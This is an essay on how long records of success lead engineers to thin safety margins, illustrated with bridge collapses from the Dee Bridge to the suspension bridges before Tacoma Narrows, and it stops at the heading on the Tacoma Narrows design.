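# How Success Erodes Safety Margins in Engineering Design

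## Safety margins and the pressure to cut them

Engineers design bridges, ropes and machines to withstand more than they expect them to face. The safety margin is the gap between what a system can withstand and what its users demand of it. This margin costs money, adds weight and can spoil a design's looks. When a type of structure works for years without trouble, designers and owners may come to see the margin as waste, and they build the next version lighter or use it for a larger job. Success-driven erosion is the reduction of a safety margin because earlier versions worked. It can continue through many sound structures before one fails.

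In *Structural Accidents and Their Causes* (1977), Paul Sibly and A. C. Walker studied major bridge collapses and found that designers had extended proven bridge types beyond the conditions in which they had worked. The engineer and historian Henry Petroski argued, from *To Engineer Is Human* (1985) onward, that long success encourages thinner margins and so leads to failure. In *Challenger: Fine-Tuning the Odds Until Something Breaks* (1988), William Starbuck and Frances Milliken described how NASA reduced its safety margins in small steps as shuttle flights kept succeeding.

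### Capacity, demand and failure modes

Capacity is the load at which a system fails, and demand is the load on it. The safety margin is capacity minus demand, so a beam that breaks at 40 tonnes and carries 10 has a margin of 30 tonnes. Its factor of safety, capacity divided by expected demand, is 4. Missouri S&T's teaching page *Allowable Stresses and Loads* defines the factor the same way and adds that a structure will presumably fail once the factor drops below 1. In *Safe Design*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2006) distinguishes safety factors, which are multiplicative, from safety margins, which are additive. The minimum distance between two aircraft in flight, for example, is a margin that doesn't involve a ratio.

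Designers apply the factor in reverse. They divide the strength of the steel by the chosen factor to get an allowable stress, then size each part so that the stress in it stays below that figure. A newer method, load and resistance factor design, replaces the single factor with several. The engineer checks that

γ₁D + γ₂L < φU

where D is the weight of the structure itself, L is the load of traffic or occupants, and U is the strength. The two γ factors normally exceed 1 and inflate the loads, while φ is below 1 and discounts the strength. A reader's comment on the blog Simanaitis Says (2013) gives one reason why φ varies. A beam that yields in bending sags visibly before it gives way. A shear failure, in which one part of the beam slides past another, can come without warning, so engineers credit less of the beam's strength against it.

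A factor of safety always applies to a single failure mode, such as bending or shear. Petroski's 1985 book *To Engineer is Human* uses the Washington Monument as an example, according to Novel Investor's notes. David Billington of Princeton calculated a factor of 9 against the monument's weight crushing the stone at its base, 9 against the wind pushing it over, and 3.5 against the wind cracking it. Wind force rises with the square of wind speed, so 3.5 corresponds to a wind a little under twice as fast as the strongest expected. The factor of 9 against crushing does not increase this margin. Petroski points out in *Design as Obviating Failure* that the Tacoma Narrows Bridge, which twisted apart in the wind in 1940, was likewise strong enough for its own weight and its traffic.

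### What the margin is for

Hansson lists five things that a factor of safety has to make up for: loads higher than foreseen, material worse than foreseen, an imperfect theory of the failure in question, unknown failure modes, and human error.

Engineers know that loads and materials vary. *Factors of safety* (2025), an engineer's blog post, uses the example of wire rope. The manufacturer publishes a breaking strength, but the strength of the steel and the diameters of the wires differ slightly from rope to rope, and the rope gets damaged in use. Nobody can know the heaviest load it will have to carry. Engineers can measure much of this variation and express it as probabilities, but they have little data on the extremes, which matter most. Hansson notes that two statistical curves may fit test results about equally well for ordinary pieces of a material, yet give very different estimates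 of how often a very weak piece occurs.

The other three items on his list concern what the designer does not know, and probabilities help much less with those. It is hard to see how a calculation could accurately allow for the chance that it is itself wrong. Hansson imagines a shipbuilder with a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship. A risk analysis finds that lifeboats would cost more than a billion dollars per life they could be expected to save. Hansson would keep the lifeboats because the analysis may be wrong, in which case leaving them out would lead to disaster. Doorn and Hansson (2011) similarly argue in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?* that risk analysis is useful for setting priorities, but engineers still need safety factors against dangers whose probability they cannot meaningfully estimate. Some writers call the factor of safety the "factor of ignorance",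 a name that best fits this use of it.

The extra steel in a girder allows for both variable traffic and failure modes the designer never thought of, and inspecting the finished girder can't show how much is there for each. Better tests and tighter quality control can justify removing some of the allowance for variation. Years of trouble-free service are much weaker grounds for removing the allowance for unknown failure modes, which may not appear until the conditions that trigger them occur.

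### Two ways a margin shrinks

Suppose the designer of the next beam uses less material, which lowers the breaking load from 40 tonnes to 20. Under a 10-tonne load, the safety factor falls from 4 to 2 and the margin from 30 tonnes to 10. If the owner instead keeps the original beam and puts 20 tonnes on it, the factor also falls to 2, but the margin falls only to 20 tonnes. The drawings will show the thinner beam but may not show the heavier load.

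Demand often grows in this unrecorded way. Nineteenth-century railways ran ever heavier and faster trains, and a bridge that was amply strong for one generation of locomotives could be barely strong enough for the next. Buildings also change use. *A history of the safety factors* (2011), a paper in the journal of Britain's Institution of Structural Engineers, is partly for engineers who appraise old buildings. Before they approve a new use, they need the original designers' stresses and safety factors to work out what load the floors can take.

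Demand also grows when designers extrapolate by applying a proven method to something bigger. Cable-stayed bridges, whose decks hang from the towers by straight cables, came into use in Europe after the Second World War for spans of up to 1,200 feet. By the 1990s, spans were approaching 3,000 feet, according to *Patterns of Failure* (Petroski, 2006). Designers account for the greater weight of a longer span, so the calculated factor of safety may not change. The margin at risk is the one against effects that were negligible at the old size and are missing from the calculation.

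### Why success invites cutting

A structure's survival shows that its capacity exceeded every load it has met so far, but not by how much. If a beam has never carried more than 10 tonnes, its record is the same whether it would break at 11 tonnes or at 40. *Bridge Disasters in America*, a book published in 1887, warned that hundreds of bridges in the United States were standing only because they had never received a load that could come at any time. A commenter on Simanaitis Says similarly observes that modern structures rarely meet the load cases engineers design them for.

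The drawbacks of the reserve, a higher bill for steel and a deeper bridge profile, are much easier to see. The *Los Angeles Times* review *Fail-Succeed Paradox Plays a Role in Engineers' Design* illustrates this with Petroski's version of the three little pigs, in which, as long as no wolf comes, the house of twigs is a success and the brick house is overbuilt. The reviewer adds that people who copy a successful design tend to forget that the original was already as close to the limit as prudence allowed, and they make the copy lighter and cheaper.

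In *Design as Obviating Failure*, Petroski describes how this reasoning applied to suspension bridges. Clients wanted to save money and designers wanted slender lines. The older bridges had withstood weather, river and traffic for so long that their builders seemed to have thought of everything, which made it natural to ask whether the bridges were heavier than necessary. The question was reasonable, but designers could not answer it from decades of service, because material that looked superfluous for carrying traffic might be the safety margin against wind.

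Official rules can pass the same inference on to everyone. The structural engineer Galambos writes that the values of safety factors have evolved from research and from past successful and unsuccessful performance, and that they represent the profession's judgment of what is safe most of the time. A long run without collapses can therefore affect the factor itself. In the 1985 book, which Novel Investor quotes at length, Petroski describes designers and code writers growing confident about a familiar type of structure and agreeing that future examples need a smaller factor. The margin also looks absurd to anyone who mistakes the precision of a calculation for the accuracy of its prediction. *A history of the safety factors* remarks that engineers now calculate loads and stresses to a precision of 0.01 percent and then add a margin of 50 to 100 percent.

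Petroski allows that a near copy of a working design, built for a nearly identical setting, is usually safe because both the model and the copy have some reserve strength. Even then, the model's good record may not fully apply to the copy, because the first bridge may have had flawless steel, careful maintenance and light traffic that the second may lack. The record becomes still weaker evidence of safety with every change that makes the new structure lighter or larger.

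### The case for cutting

Thinner margins are not always a mistake, and some engineers have defended accepting occasional structural failures. They argue that if no structure ever failed, engineers would be too conservative and society would be wasting resources that it could better use elsewhere. Petroski reports this argument at the end of *Patterns of Failure*, citing Sir Alfred Pugsley's 1968 book on suspension bridges. Pugsley was professor of civil engineering at Bristol from 1945 to 1968, and *Sir Alfred Pugsley OBE, FREng, FRS (1903–1998)* (2009) uses his work on structural safety and suspension bridges to show his influence on current practice.

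The reasoning is economic. As a structure gets stronger, each further tonne of steel generally reduces the chance of collapse by less, while the price of a tonne stays much the same. At some point the money would prevent more deaths if it were spent on a hospital or a dangerous road. A country that had built everything far past that point would have almost no collapses, so having none suggests that it has overspent. In *The Safety of Bridges*, published the same year, Pugsley (1968) looked at how designers try to make bridges "at once adequately safe and economical" and set out to estimate how safe their bridges had actually been from the number that had collapsed since the industrial revolution.

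Engineers are expected to design economically as well as safely. *Reliability based structural design* (Vrouwenvelder, 2014) summarizes the international standard ISO 2394 as requiring structures to suit their use "in an economic way". Hansson's encyclopedia entry *Safety Factors* describes the same trade-off in nature, where a tree with a thick trunk resists storms better but may lose the competition for light to taller, slimmer neighbors. Climate policy has added another reason to save material. In 2026, the Institution of Structural Engineers asked entrants for its annual essay award a question about structural efficiency, embodied carbon (the emissions from making and moving building materials) and public safety.

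Pugsley's argument holds for a large stock of structures taken together. An engineer cannot use it to tell from the clean record of one bridge, or one type of bridge, whether that bridge is too strong. The argument also requires an estimate of the chance of collapse, which nobody can make for failure modes that have not been identified. An engineer who has loaded test beams until they broke knows roughly where the limit lies and can cut the margin with some confidence. Success-driven erosion is cutting the margin without that knowledge, only because the last ten bridges stood.

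### Decay, neglect and error

Many structures fail without anyone having deliberately cut their safety margins. *Bridge Disasters in America* estimated that forty or more bridges a year failed in the United States in the 1880s, and blamed nearly all the disasters on defects that an efficient inspection system would easily have found. Blockley (1977), in *Analysis of Structural Failures*, assessed 23 major structural accidents and found that various human errors were the main causes.

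The suspension bridge at Point Pleasant, on the Ohio River, lost capacity over the years through decay, without anyone choosing to reduce it. It hung from chains of 50-foot steel links instead of the usual wire cables. Corrosion sped up the growth of fatigue cracks in the links, whose design also made them hard to inspect. In 1967 one link broke, its load shifted to the neighboring links, and the bridge fell during rush hour, killing 46 people.

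The walkways in the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City collapsed in 1981 because of plain error, killing 114 people. No one had argued that they could be weaker because earlier walkways had held. According to Novel Investor's notes, the original design was only about 60 percent as strong as the building codes required. It hung two walkways, one above the other, from the same long rods, so that each walkway passed its own weight to the ceiling. A later change hung the lower walkway from the upper one, so the connections under the upper walkway had to hold both. This roughly doubled the force on those connections and left the structure barely able to support itself, with a factor of safety close to 1. The *Los Angeles Times* reviewer attributes the collapse to the failure to analyze the new arrangement.

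The categories can overlap. If an authority stops inspecting its bridges because none has fallen for thirty years, the decay that follows is partly a result of that success. Blockley's "human errors of one form or another" is also broad enough to include misplaced faith in a proven design, so his result does not show how often success erodes margins. To attribute a failure to earlier success, an investigator needs evidence that someone made a decision that reduced the margin and that the earlier success was a reason for it. A long run of good results before the collapse is not enough evidence, because corrosion and arithmetic mistakes also cause failures in designs with excellent records.

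## How a proven bridge design outgrows its assumptions

Sibly and Walker wanted to explain why well-established types of bridge suddenly produced disasters. Their 1977 paper grew out of the doctoral thesis Sibly wrote at the University of London under Walker's supervision. According to Petroski (American Scientist, 2004), the thesis dealt mainly with failures caused by extrapolation. Sibly studied four large metal bridges that had collapsed: the Dee and Tay bridges in Britain, the Quebec Bridge in Canada and the Tacoma Narrows suspension bridge in the United States. He also briefly discussed the steel bridge at Milford Haven in Wales, which fell during construction in 1970.

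Accounts of the study differ on its size. The forensic engineer Sean Brady writes that Sibly and Walker examined 143 accidents. But Scheer (2010), in *Failed Bridges*, credits a table of 143 bridge failures to another engineer, D. W. Smith, and describes Sibly and Walker's work as a history of four failures. Petroski describes the thesis the same way, so the larger number is probably a mix-up. A pattern across 143 accidents would give some indication of how often success leads to failure, but four histories chosen because they involved extrapolation can show only how it happens.

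### The mechanism

Engineers designing a new type of bridge reason carefully from fundamentals and take little for granted, as Petroski puts it in *Historic Bridge Failures and Caveats for Future Designs* (2012). The early bridges stand, and the calculations behind them become routine.

Every routine calculation leaves out some effect that is negligible at the size of the early bridges. An engineer who knows what the method omits, and why, also knows when to include it. According to Sibly and Walker, the profession gradually forgets the basis of the method and the limits within which it is valid. Meanwhile, as bridges get larger, the omitted effect grows faster than those in the calculation, until it determines whether the bridge stands.

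The bridge that eventually collapses is as strong as the accepted design method requires, but it fails in a mode that nobody calculated. Sibly and Walker blamed the "unwitting introduction of a new type of behaviour" and imagined a designer, "perhaps a little complacent", who had "simply extended the design method once too often". They also found that each type of bridge had shown signs of the new behavior before the collapse, but that engineers had not acted on them.

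Sibly described each collapse as occurring when spans were getting longer, structures were getting more slender, engineers were growing more confident in their analysis, or the factor of safety was falling, usually with several of these happening together. This description is loose because any one of these trends is enough to meet it, and most ambitious bridges of the last two centuries would do so, including those that never had problems. The claim that a secondary effect becomes a primary one is more useful because an investigator can check it against the physics of a particular bridge.

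### Why size changes what matters

Suppose an engineer takes a 500-foot bridge and enlarges every dimension in the same proportion. The weight grows with the volume, and so with the cube of the length. The cross-sections of the members that carry the weight grow only with the square. Stress is force divided by area, so the stress from the bridge's own weight rises in direct proportion to length:

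self-weight stress ∝ L³ / L² = L

If self-weight takes up 20 percent of the allowable stress at 500 feet, it takes up 80 percent at 2,000 feet.

| Span | Weight (500 ft = 1) | Cross-section (500 ft = 1) | Allowable stress used by self-weight | Left for everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 ft | 1 | 1 | 20% | 80% |
| 1,000 ft | 8 | 4 | 40% | 60% |
| 2,000 ft | 64 | 16 | 80% | 20% |

At a span of 2,500 feet, this bridge could support only its own weight. Designers change the proportions or use stronger steel as spans grow, so the table shows a tendency and does not describe any actual bridge.

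The same percentage error in estimating weight also matters more on a larger bridge. If a bridge is 10 percent heavier than the designer assumed, self-weight at 500 feet takes up 22 percent of the allowable stress instead of 20, which uses one-fortieth of the stress left for other loads. At 2,000 feet, it takes up 88 percent instead of 80, which uses two-fifths of what was left. Rough weight estimates that never caused problems on smaller bridges could cause serious ones on a larger bridge.

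Members in compression have a further weakness. A long, thin strut under a growing load usually bows sideways and folds well before the material crushes. This is buckling. For an ideal slender strut whose ends are free to rotate, the load at which it buckles is

P = π²EI / L²

where E is the stiffness of the material, I measures the resistance of the cross-section to bending, and L is the length. If the engineer doubles the length and keeps the same cross-section, the buckling load falls to a quarter. The strength of the steel does not appear in the formula, so stronger steel doesn't help. If the engineer enlarges the cross-section in proportion to the length, the stress at which the strut buckles stays the same, but the stress from self-weight keeps rising toward it.

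### The Dee Bridge, 1847

In the 1840s British railway engineers built many bridges from cast-iron beams, which foundries rarely made longer than about 30 feet. To cross wider gaps, engineers joined several beams end to end and added wrought-iron ties as a precaution. Robert Stephenson, a leading engineer of the day, was responsible for a bridge of this type over the River Dee, on the Chester and Holyhead Railway. Its span of almost 100 feet was the longest of its kind.

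The Inspector General to the Board of Trade, the government department that oversaw railway safety, passed the bridge in 1846. In a 2003 study of Stephenson's iron bridges, quoted by Petroski in American Scientist, James Sutherland reports that the inspector opposed this form of trussing and "virtually admitted" approving the bridge because so many apparently successful ones already existed. This is unusually direct evidence that past success affected a safety decision.

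The bridge collapsed in 1847, just after a load of gravel was added to its roadbed. An inquest followed, then a royal commission on the use of iron in railway bridges, but Stephenson escaped blame.

According to Brady's summary, Sibly and Walker attribute the failure to lateral torsional buckling. When a tall beam bends under a load, its upper edge is compressed. If the beam is long enough, that edge can move sideways like an overloaded strut, twisting the whole beam. A short beam is stiff enough sideways for a designer to ignore the effect. The ties also made the Dee girders less safe than they looked. They pulled on the beams, adding compression and bending, though engineers thought of them as reserve strength.

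In his reassessment, Sutherland argues that it would be wrong to blame one person for the misconception about how these girders behaved, and describes "group myopia" among many of the most distinguished engineers of the day. This supports Sibly and Walker's view that the accepted method was at fault, but gives less support to the idea that engineers had forgotten its limits. If leading engineers misunderstood the girders from the start, they had no earlier knowledge to forget. The Dee bridge is a case of past success hiding ignorance, which can happen much faster than engineers forget what they once knew.

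### The Tay Bridge, 1879

Thomas Bouch's railway bridge over the Tay estuary at Dundee was the longest bridge in the world when it was completed in 1878. Its length came from the number of its spans, none of which was longer than those engineers had already built elsewhere. On December 28, 1879, the 13 highest girders fell into the river during a storm, along with a train carrying 75 passengers.

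Wind is the best candidate for a secondary effect that became primary. Tall piers in an open estuary catch more wind than the piers of a low inland bridge, and the force acts higher above the foundations. Petroski writes that Bouch had allowed for a maximum wind force barely one-fifth of what the bridge may have met that night. The court of inquiry blamed the piers' cross-bracing and its fastenings, which were too weak for the gale. Two of the court's three members added that earlier gales had strained the bridge, according to *A conflict of interest at the Tay Bridge Disaster Inquiry* (2024). Observers would have taken the bridge's survival of those gales as evidence that it was strong enough, although the gales were weakening it.

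The weakness was also hard for outsiders to see. *January 1880*, The Engineer's look back at its own coverage, reports that the magazine's writers found no obvious engineering fault in the weeks after the disaster and had great faith in the cross-bracing.

Most of the other evidence points to poor work. Henry Rothery, who presided over the court, called the bridge "badly designed, badly constructed, and badly maintained". The Spectator reported in July 1880 that he thought its defects would have brought it down sooner or later. The foundry had supplied inferior cast iron. *Tom Martin's Tay Bridge Disaster Web Pages* cites the court's view that the bridge could have survived the storm if its piers and bracing had been properly built and maintained, though its factor of safety would have been below the 4 to 5 that was normal at the time. The court therefore thought that the design left too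 little margin, and that bad construction and upkeep removed what there was.

More than a century later, Peter Lewis and Ken Reynolds reexamined the disaster in *Forensic engineering* (2002). They scanned and enhanced photographs of the wreckage and found many broken lugs, the cast-iron projections that held the ends of the tie bars. This suggested to them that the structure was loosely held together and swayed too far whenever a train crossed, until the repeated movement broke the lugs by fatigue. They argued that the high girders could all have fallen together only if they had been weak from the beginning or badly weakened by that night. The Open University's *Myths persist* therefore counts the belief that wind alone destroyed the bridge as a myth.

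The Tay Bridge is a poor example of a design that outgrew its method. Engineers already knew that wind pushes on bridges, but Bouch used far too low a figure for wind pressure. These findings don't show that he chose the figure because earlier bridges had stood. Loose joints and bad iron could have destroyed a bridge of ordinary length.

### The Quebec Bridge, 1907

At the time of the Tay disaster, Bouch was also working on a suspension bridge over the Firth of Forth. The job passed to John Fowler and Benjamin Baker, who built a massive cantilever bridge instead. In a cantilever bridge, an arm reaches out from each main pier toward the middle of the river, and a shorter span hangs between the two tips. An anchor arm behind each pier balances the load. The lower members of the arms are in compression. Most engineers had little experience with large cantilevers, but the success of the Forth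 Bridge encouraged them to copy it wherever heavy trains had to cross wide water.

The bridge over the St. Lawrence near Quebec was to have a main span of 1,800 feet, almost 100 feet longer than the Forth's and the longest of its type in the world. Theodore Cooper, the consulting engineer, had first planned 1,600 feet. He lengthened the span late in the design so that the piers could stand closer to shore, according to ENR's *Construction History*. Under the scaling rule, this increase adds about 42 percent to the weight and 12.5 percent to the stress that the weight causes.

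On August 29, 1907, the unfinished Quebec Bridge collapsed, killing 75 of the 86 workers present. The Royal Commission's *Quebec Bridge Inquiry Report* (1908) traced the collapse to the defective design of the lower chords of an anchor arm, the long compression members along its bottom edge. The weather had been normal, the steel was good, and the load was what the builders should have expected at that stage.

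Much of the report fits Sibly and Walker's account. The three commissioners, Holgate, Kerry and Galbraith, found that nobody involved in the general design fully appreciated the size of the work or how little data they had. The designers had not made the special studies needed to confirm their judgment. The profession did not know enough about large steel columns to design such a bridge economically, and a safe one would have needed considerably more metal. In an appendix comparing the chords of several large cantilever bridges, the commissioners noted that eminent engineers had designed them on very different principles. They concluded that there was not yet an established method for designing large compression members and that everything depended on the individual engineer's judgment.

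The bridge's own weight was a second problem. Peter Szlapka, the designing engineer at the Phoenix Bridge Company, assumed too low a figure for it and did not revise it. Cooper accepted the figure. The commissioners thought this error would have condemned the bridge even if the chords had been strong enough, because the stresses in the finished structure would have far exceeded what the specifications allowed. Their finding does not attribute the error to the added 200 feet of span.

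Other findings fit Sibly and Walker's account less well. In that account, engineers provide the strength that accepted practice demands, but the specifications at Quebec allowed higher stresses than any that past practice had established, and everyone concerned accepted them without protest. A reviewer could have noticed this departure by comparing the allowed stresses with those for earlier bridges.

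Supervision was also weak. The Quebec Bridge and Railway Company did not appoint an experienced bridge engineer as chief engineer, and the commission found that this made its oversight loose and inefficient. Cooper, who in practice filled that role, never visited the site. Szlapka did visit, but Petroski points out that he had no field experience and could not interpret the warning signs. The commissioners believed that nothing done after August 27 could have saved the bridge, though better judgment on the 29th might have saved the workers.

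Past success played a part at Quebec, mainly through Cooper's own career. His reputation took the place of checks that a bridge of record size needed. The commissioners thought his professional record justified his appointment and the complete confidence that the government and both companies had placed in him. They also ruled out a desire to economize as the cause of the errors.

### Milford Haven and West Gate, 1970

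A steel box girder is a long hollow box of steel plates, with stiffeners to keep the plates flat. In *Learning from history*, the bridge engineer Ian Firth describes it as a relatively new technology that had developed rapidly in the 1960s. By 1970, dozens of these bridges were being planned or built in Britain alone.

The builders of the planned seven-span bridge at Milford Haven worked outward from the supports, adding sections with nothing underneath. On June 2, 1970, one span had reached 61 meters over the River Cleddau when it buckled above a support and fell, killing four people, according to Engineers Ireland's *West Gate Bridge collapse*. On October 15 that year, a 112-meter span of the West Gate Bridge in Melbourne collapsed during construction and killed 35.

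Brady reports that Sibly and Walker explained both cases the same way. The plates buckled because they were slightly out of shape and because welding had left stresses in them. These defects were the secondary factor here. A plate in compression behaves somewhat like a wide strut, so if it starts with a slight bow, the load tends to increase the bow. Welding heats the steel unevenly, and as the metal cools, some parts are left in compression before the bridge carries any load. Designers can neglect both effects in thick, compact members, but together they can make a wide, thin plate much weaker than a simple calculation predicts.

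Events on site also played a large part in the West Gate collapse. The contractors assembled the span as two half-girders, lifted them separately and tried to join them at the top. The halves were mismatched by 110 millimeters, according to Create's *West Gate Bridge collapse engineering lessons*. To push the higher half down, the builders placed ten eight-tonne concrete blocks on it, and a plate in the upper surface buckled. They then removed bolts from a joint near the middle of the span to flatten the buckle, and the span fell. Museums Victoria quotes the royal commission as having no doubt that removing the bolts set off the collapse.

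Warnings preceded the West Gate collapse. The Milford Haven bridge had collapsed only four months earlier. Survivors recalled feeling the West Gate span move in the days before it fell, according to Monash Lens' *Remembering the West Gate Bridge collapse 50 years on* (2020). The buckle was also a sign that the plate had reached its limit, but the builders treated it as a problem of fit.

*Contractual lessons from construction failures* (Charrett, 2009) records that the commission sat for 80 days and heard 52 witnesses. According to a 1971 newspaper report in the archive Papers Past, the commission called the disaster inexcusable and blamed the firms building the steel spans for miscalculations, poor communication and "sheer inefficiency". These faults are hard to attribute to a design method, since no ordinary method would have covered placing 80 tonnes of concrete on a half-joined girder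 and then removing its bolts.

Milford Haven is better evidence for Sibly and Walker, because the span there failed while being erected by a standard method. A third collapse also supports their view. In November 1971, a box girder bridge over the Rhine near Koblenz, with a central span of 236 meters, buckled while its builders were extending it in the same way, and 12 people died. Failures in three countries within 18 months suggest a gap in what engineers generally knew, and a British committee of inquiry later wrote radically new design rules. Firth's dates, however, make it unlikely that engineers had forgotten what they once knew. They had applied the design faster than they learned its limits, and it had spread widely within about a decade, so many of its original designers must still have been working.

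### How far the cases support the mechanism

The best-supported part of the mechanism is the growth of a neglected effect. Sideways buckling at the Dee, large compression members at Quebec and imperfect plates in the box girders all mattered more as structures became longer or thinner. The Tay fits this pattern only loosely. Tacoma Narrows is the clearest case of forgetting, because designers had gradually dropped the stiffening that earlier engineers used against wind. In the other cases, engineers seem to have passed the limits of a method before anyone had worked them out.

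To prevent these failures, engineers could have recovered forgotten limits from the original designers' papers, but they would have needed new tests or analysis to find limits that nobody had ever known. The Quebec commissioners complained that the bridge's designers had not carried out such studies.

The cases cannot show how common the mechanism is, because Sibly chose them out of an interest in extrapolation and chose only bridges that fell. Smith's survey of 143 failures is broader. According to Scheer, floods caused almost half of them, and damage from ship collisions was rising rapidly. Only one resulted from an inaccurate structural analysis. That is compatible with Sibly and Walker, since an analysis can be accurate in everything it covers and still omit the effect that destroys the bridge. The number of floods is a stronger reason for caution, because a flood can wash away a pier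 even when the designer was not complacent.

Scheer, who catalogued 536 failures of bridges and their temporary supports, rejects Petroski's paradox that success leads to failure and failure to success as "too far fetched". He says bridge disasters often have banal causes, and he names bad workmanship and a failure to think through how an accident might happen as main causes. Yet he accepts that successful structures have sometimes led to later failures, when seemingly unimportant changes in size or slenderness turned secondary factors into major ones. He also regards some extrapolation as unavoidable, because nobody can build a full-size trial version of a large bridge and test it to destruction. He therefore disagrees with Petroski mostly about how often success leads to failure.

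To settle that question, researchers would need to follow whole families of bridges, including those that became just as long and slender but never failed. Sibly admitted that predicting failures would take extensive data collection and analysis.

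## Suspension bridges from Brooklyn to Tacoma Narrows

American suspension bridges come close to being such a family. For almost sixty years after the Brooklyn Bridge opened in 1883, designers made them longer and lighter. Most of the famous ones still carry traffic, but the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State collapsed in November 1940, four months after it opened. Petroski used these bridges as his fullest example of how success leads engineers into failure.

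### Petroski's thesis

In the preface to his 1985 book, which Alex Groce quotes in a review for software engineers, Petroski names "the obviation of failure" as the first objective of design. An engineer with this aim considers how a structure might fail and finds a way to prevent each failure. Petroski argued that designs begun this way tend to succeed.

Petroski points out in *Success Through Failure* that a successful structure works for many reasons, one of which may be luck. A designer who copies it may leave out the part that prevented a failure. Petroski calls the alternation of success and failure the "paradox of engineering design", a phrase quoted in the University of Houston's *Forgetting Failure*.

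He illustrates the paradox by imagining that the Titanic never hit the iceberg. Each safe crossing of the Atlantic strengthens its reputation as unsinkable. Rival companies copy the design but make their ships larger, sleeker and cheaper, with lighter hulls and fewer lifeboats. All the ships share the original's weakness, and eventually one of them hits an iceberg. Northwestern Engineering's *Success and Failure in Engineering*, a report on a lecture he gave in 2012, adds that the imitators would have kept the faulty bulkheads and used fewer rivets.

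Nobody can test this alternative history, so it explains the thesis but is not evidence for it. Another ship might have hit an iceberg within a year, and designers might have learned the same lesson before many copies were built. Petroski's shorter version in the lecture, that "prolonged success leads to failure", is also too easy to confirm, because any familiar type of structure that fails has succeeded before. Suspension bridges are a better test, since their dimensions show what designers removed and when.

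### Roebling's defenses against wind

Wind destroyed or seriously damaged ten suspension bridges between 1818 and 1889, three in the United States and seven in Europe, according to *1940 Narrows Bridge*, a history by the Washington State Department of Transportation. *Errors Bridge Centuries* (Levitsky and Petroski, 2009) mentions the Menai Strait bridge in Wales, the Brighton Chain Pier in England, and Charles Ellet's bridge over the Ohio River at Wheeling, which a storm destroyed in 1854.

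British railway engineers concluded that suspension bridges were unsuitable for trains. They worried about wind, and they thought the flexible deck would sag under a locomotive, which would then have to climb out of the dip. Robert Stephenson, the engineer of the Dee Bridge, instead crossed the Menai Strait with wrought-iron tubes large enough for trains to run inside. The tubes were strong but expensive, and they filled with smoke.

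The German-American engineer John Roebling studied the same failures to find out what a suspension bridge would need in order to survive. He decided that "storms are unquestionably the greatest enemies of suspension bridges", according to Petroski (2007), and he used several defenses together:

- A heavy deck, because wind has difficulty moving a large mass.
- Girders and stiffening trusses, which are deep frameworks running along the deck, to keep the roadway in shape.
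- Stays, which are straight cables running diagonally from the towers to the deck, to check any movement that began.

Roebling applied these principles to a railway bridge over the Niagara Gorge. Stephenson wrote to him that if Roebling's bridge succeeded, his own was "a magnificent blunder". The Niagara bridge opened in 1855 and became the first suspension bridge to carry trains. Roebling then designed a bridge at Cincinnati and the Brooklyn Bridge, which his son Washington finished after his death.

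### What later designers removed

Designers dropped the stays first. In American Scientist, Petroski writes that twentieth-century designers considered them redundant. The Williamsburg Bridge in New York, which opened in 1903, had none. Its 1,600-foot span was only a few feet longer than Brooklyn's, and it had an extremely deep truss. The Benjamin Franklin Bridge in Philadelphia followed in 1926 with a record span of 1,750 feet, still less than 10 percent longer than Brooklyn's. Both bridges carried city traffic and transit tracks, which made them wide and heavy, so they kept two of Roebling's defenses.

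The George Washington Bridge, which opened in New York in 1931, was a much larger step. Its span of 3,500 feet beat the record of the Ambassador Bridge in Detroit by 95 percent, according to Petroski. Its designer, Othmar Ammann, also left out the stiffening truss. The deck and cables were so massive that the wind hardly moved them. In 1937 the Golden Gate Bridge, which did have a truss, extended the record by another 20 percent, to 4,200 feet.

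By the late 1930s, many new bridges were going up in remote places where two lanes were enough. Their decks were narrow and light, and designers often stiffened them with shallow plate girders, which are solid steel beams along the edges of the roadway. The table uses WSDOT's dimensions but omits the truss depth for the George Washington Bridge because it opened without a truss.

| Bridge | Opened | Main span | Depth of truss or girder | Width | Span ÷ depth | Span ÷ width |
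|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| George Washington | 1931 | 3,500 ft | no truss | 106 ft | – | 33 |
| Golden Gate | 1937 | 4,200 ft | 25 ft | 90 ft | 168 | 47 |
| Bronx-Whitestone | 1939 | 2,300 ft | 11 ft | 74 ft | 209 | 31 |
| Tacoma Narrows | 1940 | 2,800 ft | 8 ft | 39 ft | 350 | 72 |

The difference in weight was just as large. Tacoma's center span weighed 5,700 pounds per foot, compared with about 31,000 for the George Washington Bridge. A gust that pushed equally hard on each foot of both decks would have accelerated the Tacoma deck more than five times as much.

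Designers moved away from Roebling's principles less regularly than Petroski's phrase "steady paring down" suggests. They dropped the truss in 1931 and brought it back in 1937. The Bronx-Whitestone Bridge in New York was wider for its length than either of the two record holders before it. Tacoma Narrows was the first of these large bridges to combine a lack of stays with very little stiffness and very little weight.

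### How deflection theory justified thinner decks

Deflection theory, which came from Austria, gave designers a mathematical argument for removing the truss. Leon Moisseiff, a leading bridge engineer and mathematician, introduced the theory to American suspension bridges with the Manhattan Bridge of 1909.

When a heavy truck drives onto a suspension bridge, the cable sags under the truck and rises slightly elsewhere. In the older elastic theory, engineers calculated the forces as if the cable kept its original shape, so they needed a strong truss to spread the truck's weight along the deck. Deflection theory takes the change of shape into account. A cable under great tension resists being pulled out of its curve, much as a tight clothesline resists a finger better than a slack one. In simplified form, the equation for the deck is

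EI d⁴v/dx⁴ − H d²v/dx² = p

where v is how far the deck sinks at distance x along the span, EI is the bending stiffness of the truss or girder, H is the horizontal pull in the cables, and p is the share of the traffic load that the cables cannot take up without changing shape. The first term is the girder's resistance and the second is the cables'. Elastic theory leaves out the second, so the girder has to supply all the resistance.

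Most of the pull comes from the bridge's own weight:

H ≈ wL² / 8s

where w is the weight per foot, L is the span and s is the sag of the cable. A long, heavy bridge therefore has very stiff cables and needs little help from a truss. This was a sound reason for omitting the truss from the George Washington Bridge, at least as far as traffic was concerned.

The same formula gives a much smaller cable pull for a light bridge. The cables at Tacoma sagged by one-twelfth of the span, so their combined pull was about 24 million pounds. With the same proportion of sag, the George Washington Bridge's cables would pull with about 163 million pounds. Moisseiff nevertheless believed he "could reduce truss depth without adversely affecting bridge stiffness", according to Griggs (2022), an engineer who restores historic bridges.

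Thinner decks saved hundreds of tons of steel, and people found them more beautiful. When engineers checked these decks for wind, they treated it as a steady sideways force. Moisseiff and F. Lienhard published a paper on lateral forces in 1933. The equations for these calculations don't include time, so engineers can use them to find where a deck will come to rest under a given load, but not whether a small movement will die away or grow.

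### The Tacoma Narrows design

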